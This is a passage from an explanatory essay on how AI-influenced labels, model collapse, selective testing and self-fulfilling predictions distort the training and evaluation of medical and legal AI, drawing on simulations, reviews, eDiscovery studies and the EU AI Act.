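| Share of labels from before the AI | Retraining fixes the error if the copying rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 44% |
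| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 56% or more | any rate |

A hospital with four new labels for every old one has a threshold of 56%. If it counts each old label four times during training, the old labels carry half the weight and the threshold rises to 89%.

The old model may have missed this fracture even though the old labels were mostly right about it, because there were too few examples or the model was too crude to use them. In that case the old labels will help a better model. But the old scanner may have been unable to show the fracture at all, so radiologists labelled those patients as healthy. In that case the old labels do harm. If they make up 20% of the total and are all wrong, the threshold falls from 44% to 31%.

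Another option is to give extra weight to labels that depart from the AI's, since an expert who contradicted the AI can't have copied it. If each departure counts three times, the threshold rises to 72%. But this also magnifies the experts' own mistakes. Suppose that on another type of case the AI is always right and experts who judge for themselves are wrong 40% of the time. With triple weight, the new model would learn the experts' mistake whenever the copying rate was below 37.5%. A developer can't tell from the labels alone which type of case she has.

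### Simulated loops in intensive care

Researchers simulated such loops well before hospitals had AI-drafted reports. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues trained models to predict which patients would die, using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They worried that a doctor who believed a mistaken prediction of death might give the patient comfort care instead of treatment, and that the patient would then die. So whenever the simulated model wrongly predicted death, they changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died" with a fixed probability. They call this probability trust. It works like a copying rate but applies only to false alarms.

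In one run, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on a tenth of the data. They then updated it repeatedly at full trust and tested it on patients with unaltered labels. The false positive rate, meaning the share of survivors the model predicted would die, started at 20% and kept rising. The usual summary score, AUC, stayed flat. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't change when the model keeps the same ranking but flags patients too far down it.

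After each update, Adam and colleagues reset the alarm threshold to bring false positives back to 20%. This failed because they set it using data that included the altered labels. If 1,000 patients survive and the model flags 200 of them, those 200 are recorded as deaths, leaving only 800 recorded survivors. A threshold that flags 20% of the 800 adds 160 false alarms, which raises the actual false positive rate to 36%.

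AUC did fall with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A forest updated every year did much better than one trained only on data up to 1997 when there was no feedback loop, but did worse when there was one. A hospital in that position has to choose between an outdated model and one trained on its own errors.

Lower trust and retraining on all the data, including the original records, each slowed the rise in false positives. The best remedy was to discard the records of every new patient the model had flagged, since only those patients could have false labels. That wouldn't work for the missed fracture, because its false labels are on scans that the AI passed as normal, and a developer can hardly discard all of those.

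Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, criticised earlier work on such loops for assuming that doctors neglect patients to an unrealistic degree and rigidly follow wrong predictions. They used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate a loop that arises when predictions are right. The model predicts that a patient will die, doctors intervene, and the patient lives. The patient's record then links signs of high risk with survival, so the next model trained on such records underestimates how dangerous those signs are.

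Vaid and colleagues set the model to catch 90% of deaths and retrained it at regular intervals. Even if only 5% of its correct warnings saved a patient, and so altered that patient's label, one retraining reduced AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly predicted would live, fell from 44% to 27%. Performance levelled off after a round or two. Removing the affected patients from the data, or marking them for the model, did not fully restore performance.

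Using one model can also degrade the training data for another. In a second simulation, a hospital first used a model that predicts kidney injury and later trained one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. Vaid and colleagues also ran the two models at the same time. Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which can make the other model's prediction outdated. When doctors acted on 75% of the correct warnings, they invalidated 5,841 kidney predictions and 6,962 death predictions.

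*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on models that change what they predict. It distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, which bring about the predicted outcome, from self-negating loops, which prevent it. Adam and colleagues simulated the first kind, and Vaid and colleagues studied the second. A radiologist who copies a model's missed fracture creates neither, because her label doesn't change whether the bone is broken. Vaid and colleagues consider diagnostic models immune to self-negating loops because treatment can't change what a patient already had. In diagnosis, the main danger to the labels is therefore that clinicians copy the model's output.

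### Training on nothing but AI output

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 synthetic items, including clinical notes, X-ray reports and X-ray images. In the main experiments, a model was trained on real records and then produced a synthetic set. The next model was trained only on that set, which no doctor had corrected, and produced another, and so on for four generations.

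One series used 216,307 real radiology reports and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The original model's reports contained about 12,000 different words, and the fourth generation's about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample of reports that He and colleagues examined, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. But GPT-2 received only the heading "Findings:" and generated a likely continuation, so its reports did not describe real patients and could not be checked against scans.

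In another series, closer to hospital practice, He and colleagues trained each generation of an AI system on the previous generation's reports on the same 9,781 real chest X-rays. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% by the fourth generation. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" on X-rays with critical disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

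In the derivation's terms, this is a copying rate of 100% with no old labels. The derivation predicts that errors persist, but here they multiplied, probably because a text generator overproduces common phrases. If 30% of the reports on a certain kind of X-ray mention a small nodule, the next generation may mention it in 15%, and the one after that in hardly any. He and colleagues generated the GPT-2 reports with ordinary settings that make likely words more likely and exclude the least likely ones.

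Two physicians also edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were acceptable. The physicians rewrote 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and 88% of the text from the last two generations of retrained models. Retraining made the summaries much worse, but the starting model was already poor.

Mixing in real reports helped a great deal by one measure, perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step when it predicts a text. Lower is better. GPT-2's perplexity on real reports rose from about 5.4 to 211.5 after four generations of purely synthetic training. It rose only to 8.2 when each generation trained on 25% real reports, to 6.8 with 50%, and to 6.2 with 75%. Using five times as much synthetic text made perplexity worse, at 346.6.

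He and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need 50–75% real data. With 25%, the model became much better at predicting real reports, as measured by perplexity, but its own reports did not recover their variety. They still used only 43 different words, or 93 if the researchers first selected the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones.

### Whether keeping real data prevents collapse

When models get worse by training on their own output, computer scientists call it model collapse. In the best-known demonstration, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed, according to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026). Chance alone can make rare events vanish. If a disease appears in one report per 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 reports, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, a successor trained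 only on those reports cannot learn that the disease exists.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models collapse because researchers replace the real data with synthetic data. When Gerstgrasser's team instead added synthetic data to the real data, the models did not collapse.

A very simple model shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose a program estimates the average of some quantity from a batch of measurements, generates an equally large batch around its estimate, and estimates the average again. If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of random error (measured as variance), so the tenth estimate has ten times the error of the first. If the program keeps all the batches, the second makes up half of the data, the third a third, and so on. The error that each batch contributes shrinks with the square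 of its share, and the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the original error. However long this continues, the sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

Keeping the data therefore prevents random errors from accumulating, but it doesn't correct an error that was there at the start. If the original measurements are all 5% too high, the estimate stays about 5% too high. The reply to Shumailov and colleagues is a good answer to the fear that models will decay into nonsense, but it doesn't address lock-in.

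Some later papers describe harms from synthetic data that fall short of collapse, so they don't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. *Context Collapse* reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* also cites critics who think that many of the catastrophic results depend on unrealistic training setups. Researchers now mostly discuss the conditions for collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep, and how the size of the training set changes. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), regularly adding new real data also prevents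 collapse, but critics fear that such data will run out.

### Experts as an outside check

In hospitals, unlike in most of these experiments, somebody is supposed to check the AI's output before it enters the record. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such checking in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In each round, a model generates data, a verifier (a person or a better model) accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items.

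They prove that this prevents collapse for linear regression. With enough data, each round shrinks the distance between the model and the verifier's estimate by at least a constant factor. If each round leaves 80% of the distance, about 11% remains after ten rounds. The model therefore converges to the truth if the verifier is unbiased. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model may improve at first but eventually takes on the verifier's bias.

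Yi and colleagues also tested this on a model that draws handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the drawings that a verifier rated most realistic. By the end, its error score was 21.2, nearly as good as the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had also learned from 60,000 real images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and in some cases the model got worse.

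*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) summarises work finding that a verifier's effectiveness depends on how often they accept correct labels and how often they accept incorrect ones. The same test applies to a radiologist who signs AI drafts. The expert from the worked example and the AI she checks are each right 90% of the time. If she never copies the AI, she accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so 98.8% of the labels she accepts are correct. If she copies it in 80% of cases, she accepts 98% of its correct answers and 82% of its wrong ones, so 91.5% of the labels she accepts are correct, hardly better than the AI's own 90%.

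If the AI always misses a certain kind of fracture, a radiologist can't fix the training data just by accepting or rejecting its labels, even if she judges every image for herself. All of the AI's labels for that fracture are wrong, so if the developer discards the ones she rejects, any that remain are wrong too. To correct the error, she has to write in the right label and the developer has to train on it.

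Verification can also narrow what a model produces. *NOVA* (2026) proves a lock-in theorem for systems that generate, filter and retrain. If training keeps reinforcing the outputs accepted early on, other valid outputs may never appear. Continuing to draw on a fixed, broad source of data can prevent this. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a verifier that relies on a narrow local sample can cause model collapse by discarding data that looks different from that sample. This could easily happen at a small hospital that cannot share patient data and selects training cases by comparing them with its own records.

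### What medical and legal records resemble

Hospital records don't fit either side of the collapse dispute very well. Hospitals keep their old reports, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend, and every new scan shows a real patient, so rare diseases still appear in the images even if nobody labels them. With at least some doctors correcting the drafts, hospitals should be much better off than the models in He and colleagues' experiments. It seems more realistic to worry that particular errors will become locked in than that the models will collapse.

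Old labels could long delay the point at which retraining stops correcting errors. Northwestern's 5.9 million past X-ray studies took 23 years to accumulate. If the hospitals continued at the same average pace and every new report began as an AI draft, the older reports would still make up 56% of the total after about 18 years. Until then, retraining on all the reports would correct an error at any copying rate, as long as the old reports covered that type of case and mostly got it right. A new disease or a new kind of scanner has no old labels, so the 44% threshold for the copying rate would apply from the first day.

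Developers have good reasons not to retrain on all their past data. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research in which retraining on only the past year's data worked best, because the model adapted fastest after a hospital changed its record system. In their own simulation with a feedback loop, the same approach was among the worst. A developer who follows sensible advice to discard outdated data may therefore recreate the conditions under which models collapse.

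Old labels are often less useful in law, because whether a document is relevant depends on the lawsuit, and a lawyer's labels from one dispute are little help in the next. A model trained from scratch for each lawsuit has no older labels to outweigh the copied ones, but its errors also don't carry over to the next case. Court judgments are more like hospital archives, because courts keep old judgments and add new ones.

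The evidence for these loops comes mainly from simulations. He et al. acknowledge that their simulation was accelerated and that real contamination may be more gradual. In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) warns that recursive training could make models describe cancers as harmless, but calls this chain of events speculative and says nobody has yet observed it at scale. Jan Beger, a GE HealthCare employee, describes in his newsletter *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer* a conference paper in which radiologists confirm an AI's readings, the AI learns from the confirmations, and diagnostic opinion narrows. Beger points out that this, too, is a constructed scenario, not data from a working department.

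Shih proposes that record systems automatically mark every entry that AI helped to write, and that hospitals keep separate "Human Vaults" of documents written without it. Such marks would let developers know what share of their labels was made before the AI or without it (w in the derivation), but not the copying rate.

### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into service (European Commission, *Article 15*, paragraph 4). Developers must eliminate the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the input for future operations, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

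The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include AI that helps judges research and interpret the law. The rule will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

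Even then, Article 15(4) may not cover the loop that worries the critics. Suppose a vendor trains a new model on signed reports in its own laboratory and sells it in a fixed form. The model doesn't keep learning after it goes on the market, so on a plain reading Article 15(4) doesn't cover it, even though errors copied into the reports have passed into the model. Article 10 of the Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, may fill some of this gap. Article 15(4)'s phrase "possibly biased outputs" also fits poorly with the loop that Vaid and colleagues simulated, where correct predictions cause the problem.

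Regulators could also miss lock-in because they are looking for change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use stop resembling its training data. But a locked-in error can persist without a shift, since the new labels repeat the old model's output. The Act also requires companies to monitor their products after sale, and a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this as key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. But a company that checks its product against signed reports would have the same problem as Assess-AI.

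## Whether tests and outcomes can replace expert opinion

Under Premise 1, models need expert judgments as ground truth. An obvious objection is that hospitals can judge an AI by what happens to patients instead. Whether a patient died doesn't depend on her doctor's opinion, which the AI may have influenced, so a hospital that scored its AI against such outcomes would have less reason to care whether doctors copy it.

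For some tools, outcomes can replace expert opinion very well. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, which predicts death and complications after surgery from 21 facts known before the operation. Its developers used the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals and didn't need a panel of experts to determine which patients had died. Hospitals could still count deaths even if every surgeon came to believe the calculator's predictions.

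Outcomes can also show that an AI is better than the experts, which the experts' own labels can't do. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues that no system can score higher than the answer key. A model that finds a fracture the radiologists missed is marked wrong if they wrote the key, but right if the key comes from a later scan showing the bone healing.

### How often ground truth is somebody's opinion

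Most diagnostic AI has no such key. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the ground truth was a person's reading of the same image the AI saw, and in one more the reviewers couldn't determine what it was. Only eight studies used an independent reference. Five of those checked ordinary dental X-rays against a three-dimensional scan called cone-beam CT, one used tissue under a microscope, and two used the later results of treatment. (Alkhattab and Bokhary classified the studies with the help of Claude Opus 5 and then checked each classification themselves, so their tally is made of AI-shaped labels too.)

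Even a dentist who has never seen the AI's output can't mark disease that the X-ray doesn't show. In a human cadaver study that the review cites, a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the disease that tissue samples confirmed, while cone-beam CT showed 89%.

Alkhattab and Bokhary work out what this could do to an advertised figure. Suppose an AI finds 90% of the lesions that dentists mark and raises a false alarm on 2% of the teeth they consider healthy. If the dentists mark 27% of the real lesions, and the AI treats the lesions they missed like any other healthy tooth, its true sensitivity is

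0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

A product sold as 90% sensitive would then find about a quarter of the disease. The paper presents this as a scenario, not a corrected estimate, because a real model might detect some of the disease that dentists miss.

Two studies tested the same commercial product family against different kinds of answer key. In the first, two people reading the same X-rays as the product supplied the answers, and its sensitivity was 92.3% on 60 teeth. In the second, the answers came from cone-beam CT, and its sensitivity was 47.9% on 339 other teeth, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The studies also differed in their patients and design, so the answer key can't explain the whole gap. But a dentist deciding whether to trust the product over her own eyes would learn much more from the second study.

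These better tests also depend on human judgment, since specialists interpreted the cone-beam scans and pathologists interpret biopsies. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a plan for a study of AI on prostate scans, warns that pathologists disagree about how to grade prostate cancer, particularly at the threshold the study uses to classify a cancer as significant. A pathologist might also use AI to read the biopsy. A biopsy is still a good check on an AI that reads scans, because it contains information the AI never had, and mistakes in reading the tissue will probably affect different patients from the AI's mistakes in reading the scans.

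### Who gets the test

Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 100 of them have cancer. An AI flags 80 of the 100, along with 420 healthy people, and only the people it flags get a biopsy. The hospital will record 80 cancers, all of which the AI caught, so the AI's measured sensitivity is 100% even though its true sensitivity is 80%. If 12 of the 20 missed cancers cause symptoms within two years, the hospital can revise its estimate to 80 out of 92, or 87%, which is still too high because the other eight patients are recorded as healthy.

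The AI decided who would get a biopsy result, which is a problem even if every result is correct and no pathologist copied anything. Computer scientists call such data selective labels, and medical statisticians have studied the same problem as verification bias since at least the 1970s. The hospital correctly learns that 80 of the 500 people flagged, or 16%, have cancer. But if it trains its next model on the biopsies, the training set will contain no examples of cancers the old model missed.

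*Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* (Yang, Ashton and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the effect can be. The study covered thyroid lumps that a needle sample had left undiagnosed and for which doctors had ordered a genetic test. Only removal gives a definite diagnosis, and surgeons removed 111 of the 112 lumps with a positive test but only 55 of the 292 with a negative one. Among the lumps removed, the test had been positive for 35 of 43 cancers, a sensitivity of 81%.

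The standard correction assumes that lumps left in place are as likely to be cancer as those removed after the same test result. Eight of the 55 negative lumps that surgeons removed were cancer, which suggests about 42 cancers among all 292 negative lumps. By that estimate, the test caught roughly 35 of 78 cancers, which lowers its sensitivity to 45%. This figure is probably too low, because after a negative test surgeons tended to remove lumps that were larger or had looked worse on a repeat sample. The ones they left were presumably less likely to be cancer. When Yang and colleagues made the correction separately for each brand of test, they got a sensitivity of 53%.

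They also evaluated an AI that reads ultrasound images, and no treating doctor had seen its scores. Surgeons had therefore removed 41% of the lumps it rated dangerous and 41% of those it rated safe. Once doctors start acting on such an AI, its results will be as lopsided as the genetic test's.

A hospital can avoid this bias by also checking a random sample of the patients the AI did not flag. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tests this in simulations of algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. Ignoring the difference in how often flagged and unflagged patients were checked overstated sensitivity by 0.129 on average. Planned sampling of the unflagged patients cut the error to about 0.005.

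Biopsying a random sample of patients is harder to justify than rereading a random sample of records. In the screening example, a hospital that biopsied a random tenth of the 9,500 unflagged people would perform 950 biopsies to find about two of the 20 missed cancers. It would have a 12% chance (0.9^20) of finding none and continuing to believe that the AI had caught everything. Few ethics committees would approve such a study, so most hospitals will have to rely on follow-up or a less invasive test.

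#### Reweighting the cases that remain

Selective labels can also make an AI look worse than it is. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models to predict the results of three common blood tests, so that doctors could skip tests whose results were nearly certain. They then simulated doctors following this advice, which left only the results from harder cases for evaluating the models. The models' measured AUC fell by up to 20% although the models hadn't changed, so a hospital relying on that measure might scrap a tool that was working as intended.

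Corbin and colleagues' fix is to withhold some alerts at random. If the computer withholds 5% of alerts, doctors order those tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times in the evaluation, once for itself and 19 times for tests that nobody ran. In the simulations this recovered the true AUC, which the researchers could calculate because they had started from tests that doctors had ordered and knew every result.

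The method requires that every kind of case has some chance of getting a test and that the evaluator knows this chance. Random withholding guarantees both. Without it, the evaluator has to estimate the chance from medical records, which often leave out why a doctor ordered a test. The method's estimates become erratic when the hospital withholds very few alerts, because a handful of results then get very large weights. Withholding an alert about a blood test subjects a patient to one unnecessary blood draw, which is far less harmful than the random biopsies that cancer screening would need.

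#### When the tested patients teach the wrong lesson

A model trained only on tested patients can learn a rule that is backwards for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how this happens with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some dangerous blockages of the heart's arteries show up on an ECG and others don't. Doctors confirm a blockage by threading a tube into the arteries, and they rarely do this to someone with a normal ECG unless something else, such as symptoms, worries them.

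In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with normal ECGs, 20 (2%) have a blockage that the ECG can't show. Doctors test 18 of those 20 because of their symptoms, and they also test 18 of the healthy people, so half of those tested are ill. In a second group of 1,000 people, all with abnormal ECGs, doctors test everyone and 220 are ill. A model trained only on the ECGs and test results would estimate a 50% risk for a normal ECG and 22% for an abnormal one.

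Schubert and colleagues found signs of this in real data from an emergency department. They trained three models to predict which tested patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery, and the models did well, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients whom doctors hadn't tested, the same models predicted deaths and other serious heart events over the next 30 days with AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models were evaluated on different outcomes in the two groups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, models trained on types of heart attack that show on an ECG reached 0.68 to 0.71 in the untested patients, so the events were predictable from an ECG.

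The label in the first experiment was also less objective than it looks. A cardiologist decides whether a patient gets a stent, and could follow an AI's advice in making that decision as easily as a doctor signing a report could.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A patient's outcome shows what happened under the treatment she received, but checking a prediction often requires knowing what would have happened under a different treatment. In the intensive-care simulations, doctors who acted on a false prediction of death caused the death it predicted, and those who acted on a correct warning prevented what it warned of, so the warning looked like a false alarm.

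van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its accuracy stays the same or improves. Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the people it helped.

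Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and 50 of the first group and 70 of the second survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 30 of the first group would survive that long, while the second group would do no worse.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
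| Survivors with slow tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUC rises because its predictions of poor outcomes have become more accurate. Every label in these data is correct, and none relies on expert opinion.

A fall in AUC can likewise be a good sign, if doctors treat the patients a model flags and save them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a hospital can't tell harm from benefit by the AUC alone. It also has to know how it treated patients before it adopted the model, and whether the outcome the model predicts is good or bad. Their proofs cover a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Real hospitals are more complicated, which doesn't make the AUC any easier to interpret.

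Another common check is calibration, meaning whether about 70% of the patients to whom a model gives a 70% chance of survival do survive. This check would have revealed a problem here, since the model predicted 50 survivors with fast tumours and only 30 lived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes. So a model that was well calibrated before use must lose that calibration if it improves patients' outcomes.

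One recommended approach is a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares how all their patients fare. Such a trial needs no expert labels and is the best available way to find out whether a model helps patients. However, it needs caregivers who can still work without the model. It also doesn't show which individual predictions were correct, so it can't supply labels for training the next model.

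Even the surgical risk calculator has these problems. If a surgeon sees a high predicted risk and cancels the operation, there is no surgical outcome to record. If she operates with extra precautions and the patient recovers, the prediction looks too pessimistic. Hospitals could still count deaths, but the count would partly reflect how surgeons had responded to the calculator.

### Errors that take years to appear

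Eight of the missed cancers in the screening example were still undetected after two years. If a tumour grows slowly, the hospital may not learn of the AI's error until long after it has replaced that AI.

Waiting also changes what an outcome measures. Two of the dental studies labelled X-rays by how treatment had turned out three and nine years later. Alkhattab and Bokhary count those labels as independent, but note that they test whether an AI can predict healing, not whether it can detect disease. Cancer screening has a similar problem, because a tumour that causes symptoms two years after a scan may not have existed at the time of the scan. To find out, a radiologist has to re-examine the old image and judge whether anything was visible, so the label again depends on expert opinion.

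Archives make the delay less serious. A hospital that has kept its scans from nine years ago, along with records of what happened to the patients, can test a new model on them immediately. For a common disease and a familiar kind of scanner, that may be the best test set the hospital has, and the AI could not have influenced which patients the doctors chose to biopsy. The new scanner in Froomkin and colleagues' example has no such archive.

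### Questions with no outcome to wait for

Some professional questions can't be settled by a test or an outcome. If two companies disagree about what a clause in their contract means, a court can settle the matter, but its ruling is itself a professional judgment. Similarly, we can observe whether a prisoner reoffends, but we can't tell from that whether he deserved four years or six.

In these cases the profession's judgment partly determines the right answer. A judge who overlooks a definition on page two of the contract has made a mistake, but where the text leaves room for interpretation, a clause means what competent lawyers and courts take it to mean. If a radiologist copies an AI's error and misses a fracture, an X-ray next month may still show it. But if judges adopt an AI's mistaken reading of a standard clause, after enough rulings that reading becomes the law and is no longer an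 error.

#### Relevant documents in a lawsuit

Companies in a lawsuit have to hand over the relevant documents in their files, and for more than a decade they have used machine learning to find them. Researchers have measured how much the people who label the documents disagree. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation. An expert had read a random 1,000 of them and found 73 relevant. The junior lawyers who reviewed the collection rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers had accepted.

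Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both people call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. The overlap between the expert and the junior lawyers was 0.32. In earlier studies, the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. Even when one expert judged the same documents at different times, the overlap was only 0.60 to 0.81.

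The law firm had reported that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and an older machine-learning tool found 64%. That result depended mostly on whose judgment of relevance counted, because the firm had let the junior lawyers veto the older tool's choices but not the new one's. They rejected a third of the documents the expert considered relevant, so no tool subject to their veto could have scored much above 64%. The older tool led by 64% to 59.5% when the veto applied to both tools and by 97% to 88% when it applied to neither, although without the veto it would have handed over far more irrelevant documents.

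The junior lawyers' noisy labels were still useful for training. Cormack and Grossman trained another older type of model on 2,000 of their judgments, and it agreed with the expert slightly more than the junior lawyers had, with an overlap of 0.36, presumably because it averaged out some of their individual mistakes.

#### Whether AI can write the answer key for search engines

Search engine researchers have long relied on people to judge which documents are relevant, and since 2023 they have argued about whether AI can do this instead. At TREC, a yearly competition run by the American standards agency NIST, the person who invents a search topic reads the documents that the competing systems find and marks the relevant ones. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli and colleagues (2023) found that a language model's judgments agreed closely with people's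 on which systems were better, but they still advised against giving up human judges. One of their reasons was that "LLMs are not people", and search engines exist to serve people.

Soboroff objects that finding relevant documents and judging relevance are the same task. If a model were the best available judge, engineers would build it into the search engine. The test would then compare the model with itself, and a newer model that found better documents would lose points wherever its results differed from the old one's. He concedes that human judgments also limit how good a system the test can recognize, but he thinks human performance is the right ideal for a system meant to serve people. He accepts AI judges when they have information that the systems being tested lack, or when their labels are used only as rough training data.

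In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) tested other researchers' conclusion that an AI judge called UMBRELA could replace people at TREC. Across all 75 systems, UMBRELA's ranking resembled the human one, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. Among the 20 best systems, which researchers most need to tell apart, the correlation was only 0.51. One team had also entered a system designed to score well with an AI judge, and it ranked fifth on UMBRELA's scores but 28th on the human judges' scores.

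Clarke and Dietz then simulated a competition in which every system used UMBRELA to sort its results before UMBRELA graded them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1. Human judges scored the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72, and among the top five, the systems UMBRELA ranked higher tended to rank lower with the human judges. Sorting with UMBRELA still generally improved the scores human judges gave. The better an AI judge is, the more reason developers have to build it into their systems, and it can no longer test the systems that use it.

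Some evidence does support using AI judges. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) summarises studies in which AI judges given detailed instructions matched or beat human annotators. Soboroff himself quotes a team at a large search company that found its AI labels more accurate than those of any outside labeller it had hired. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so a current one would presumably agree with people more often than UMBRELA did. This weakens the evidence from the rankings but not the argument about circularity.

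Many researchers have settled on using AI to reduce human work without eliminating it. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reaches that conclusion after finding that models and people often mark different passages of a relevant document as the useful part. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) agree in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, and add that the most faithful test of a search engine is to watch real users. User behavior is therefore a kind of outcome that search engines can be tested against. Lawsuits provide much less to test against, because the side that receives the documents never sees those that the AI left out and so can't easily complain about them.

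### DeLong's objection

The economist Brad DeLong replied to Froomkin and colleagues on the Equitable Growth website that doctors can't drop out of the process, because they define the categories and assess each diagnosis afterwards.

He is right about the categories, and the thyroid study contains an example. In 2016 specialists renamed one slow-growing thyroid tumour so that it would no longer count as cancer. This lowered the estimated cancer risk of lumps like those in the study from about 10–30% to 6–18%, although nothing had changed in the patients. No AI could have discovered the new boundary in old biopsies, because people had not yet decided on it.

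But deciding what counts as cancer doesn't reveal who has it. Doctors can assess a diagnosis afterwards only if the patient has had a test or come back ill, and 237 of the 292 thyroid lumps with a negative genetic test had no surgical diagnosis to assess. If the patient was treated because of the AI's prediction, the AI helped cause the result that the doctor is assessing. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' example, the model recommends nothing and uses one easily understood fact, but people die because of how the hospital acts on its predictions. DeLong expected trouble only when systems begin to recommend treatments that they can't explain.

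His objection is most persuasive for conditions that have no test, such as depression, but it isn't obvious that the doctor's judgment should settle those cases. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, used the records of 644,387 American adults to train one model on doctors' diagnoses of depression and another on patients' answers to a standard questionnaire. The models relied on different information, and the one trained on diagnoses gave much more weight to demographic facts about the patient. They also cite a study in which primary care doctors diagnosed depression in only 37.7% of the patients who scored high on the questionnaire. Neither the diagnoses nor the questionnaire answers are clearly correct. But patients answer the questionnaire themselves, so a clinic whose doctors all followed the same AI would still have one account of depression that didn't come from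 the AI.

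## Comparing AI with people who work without it

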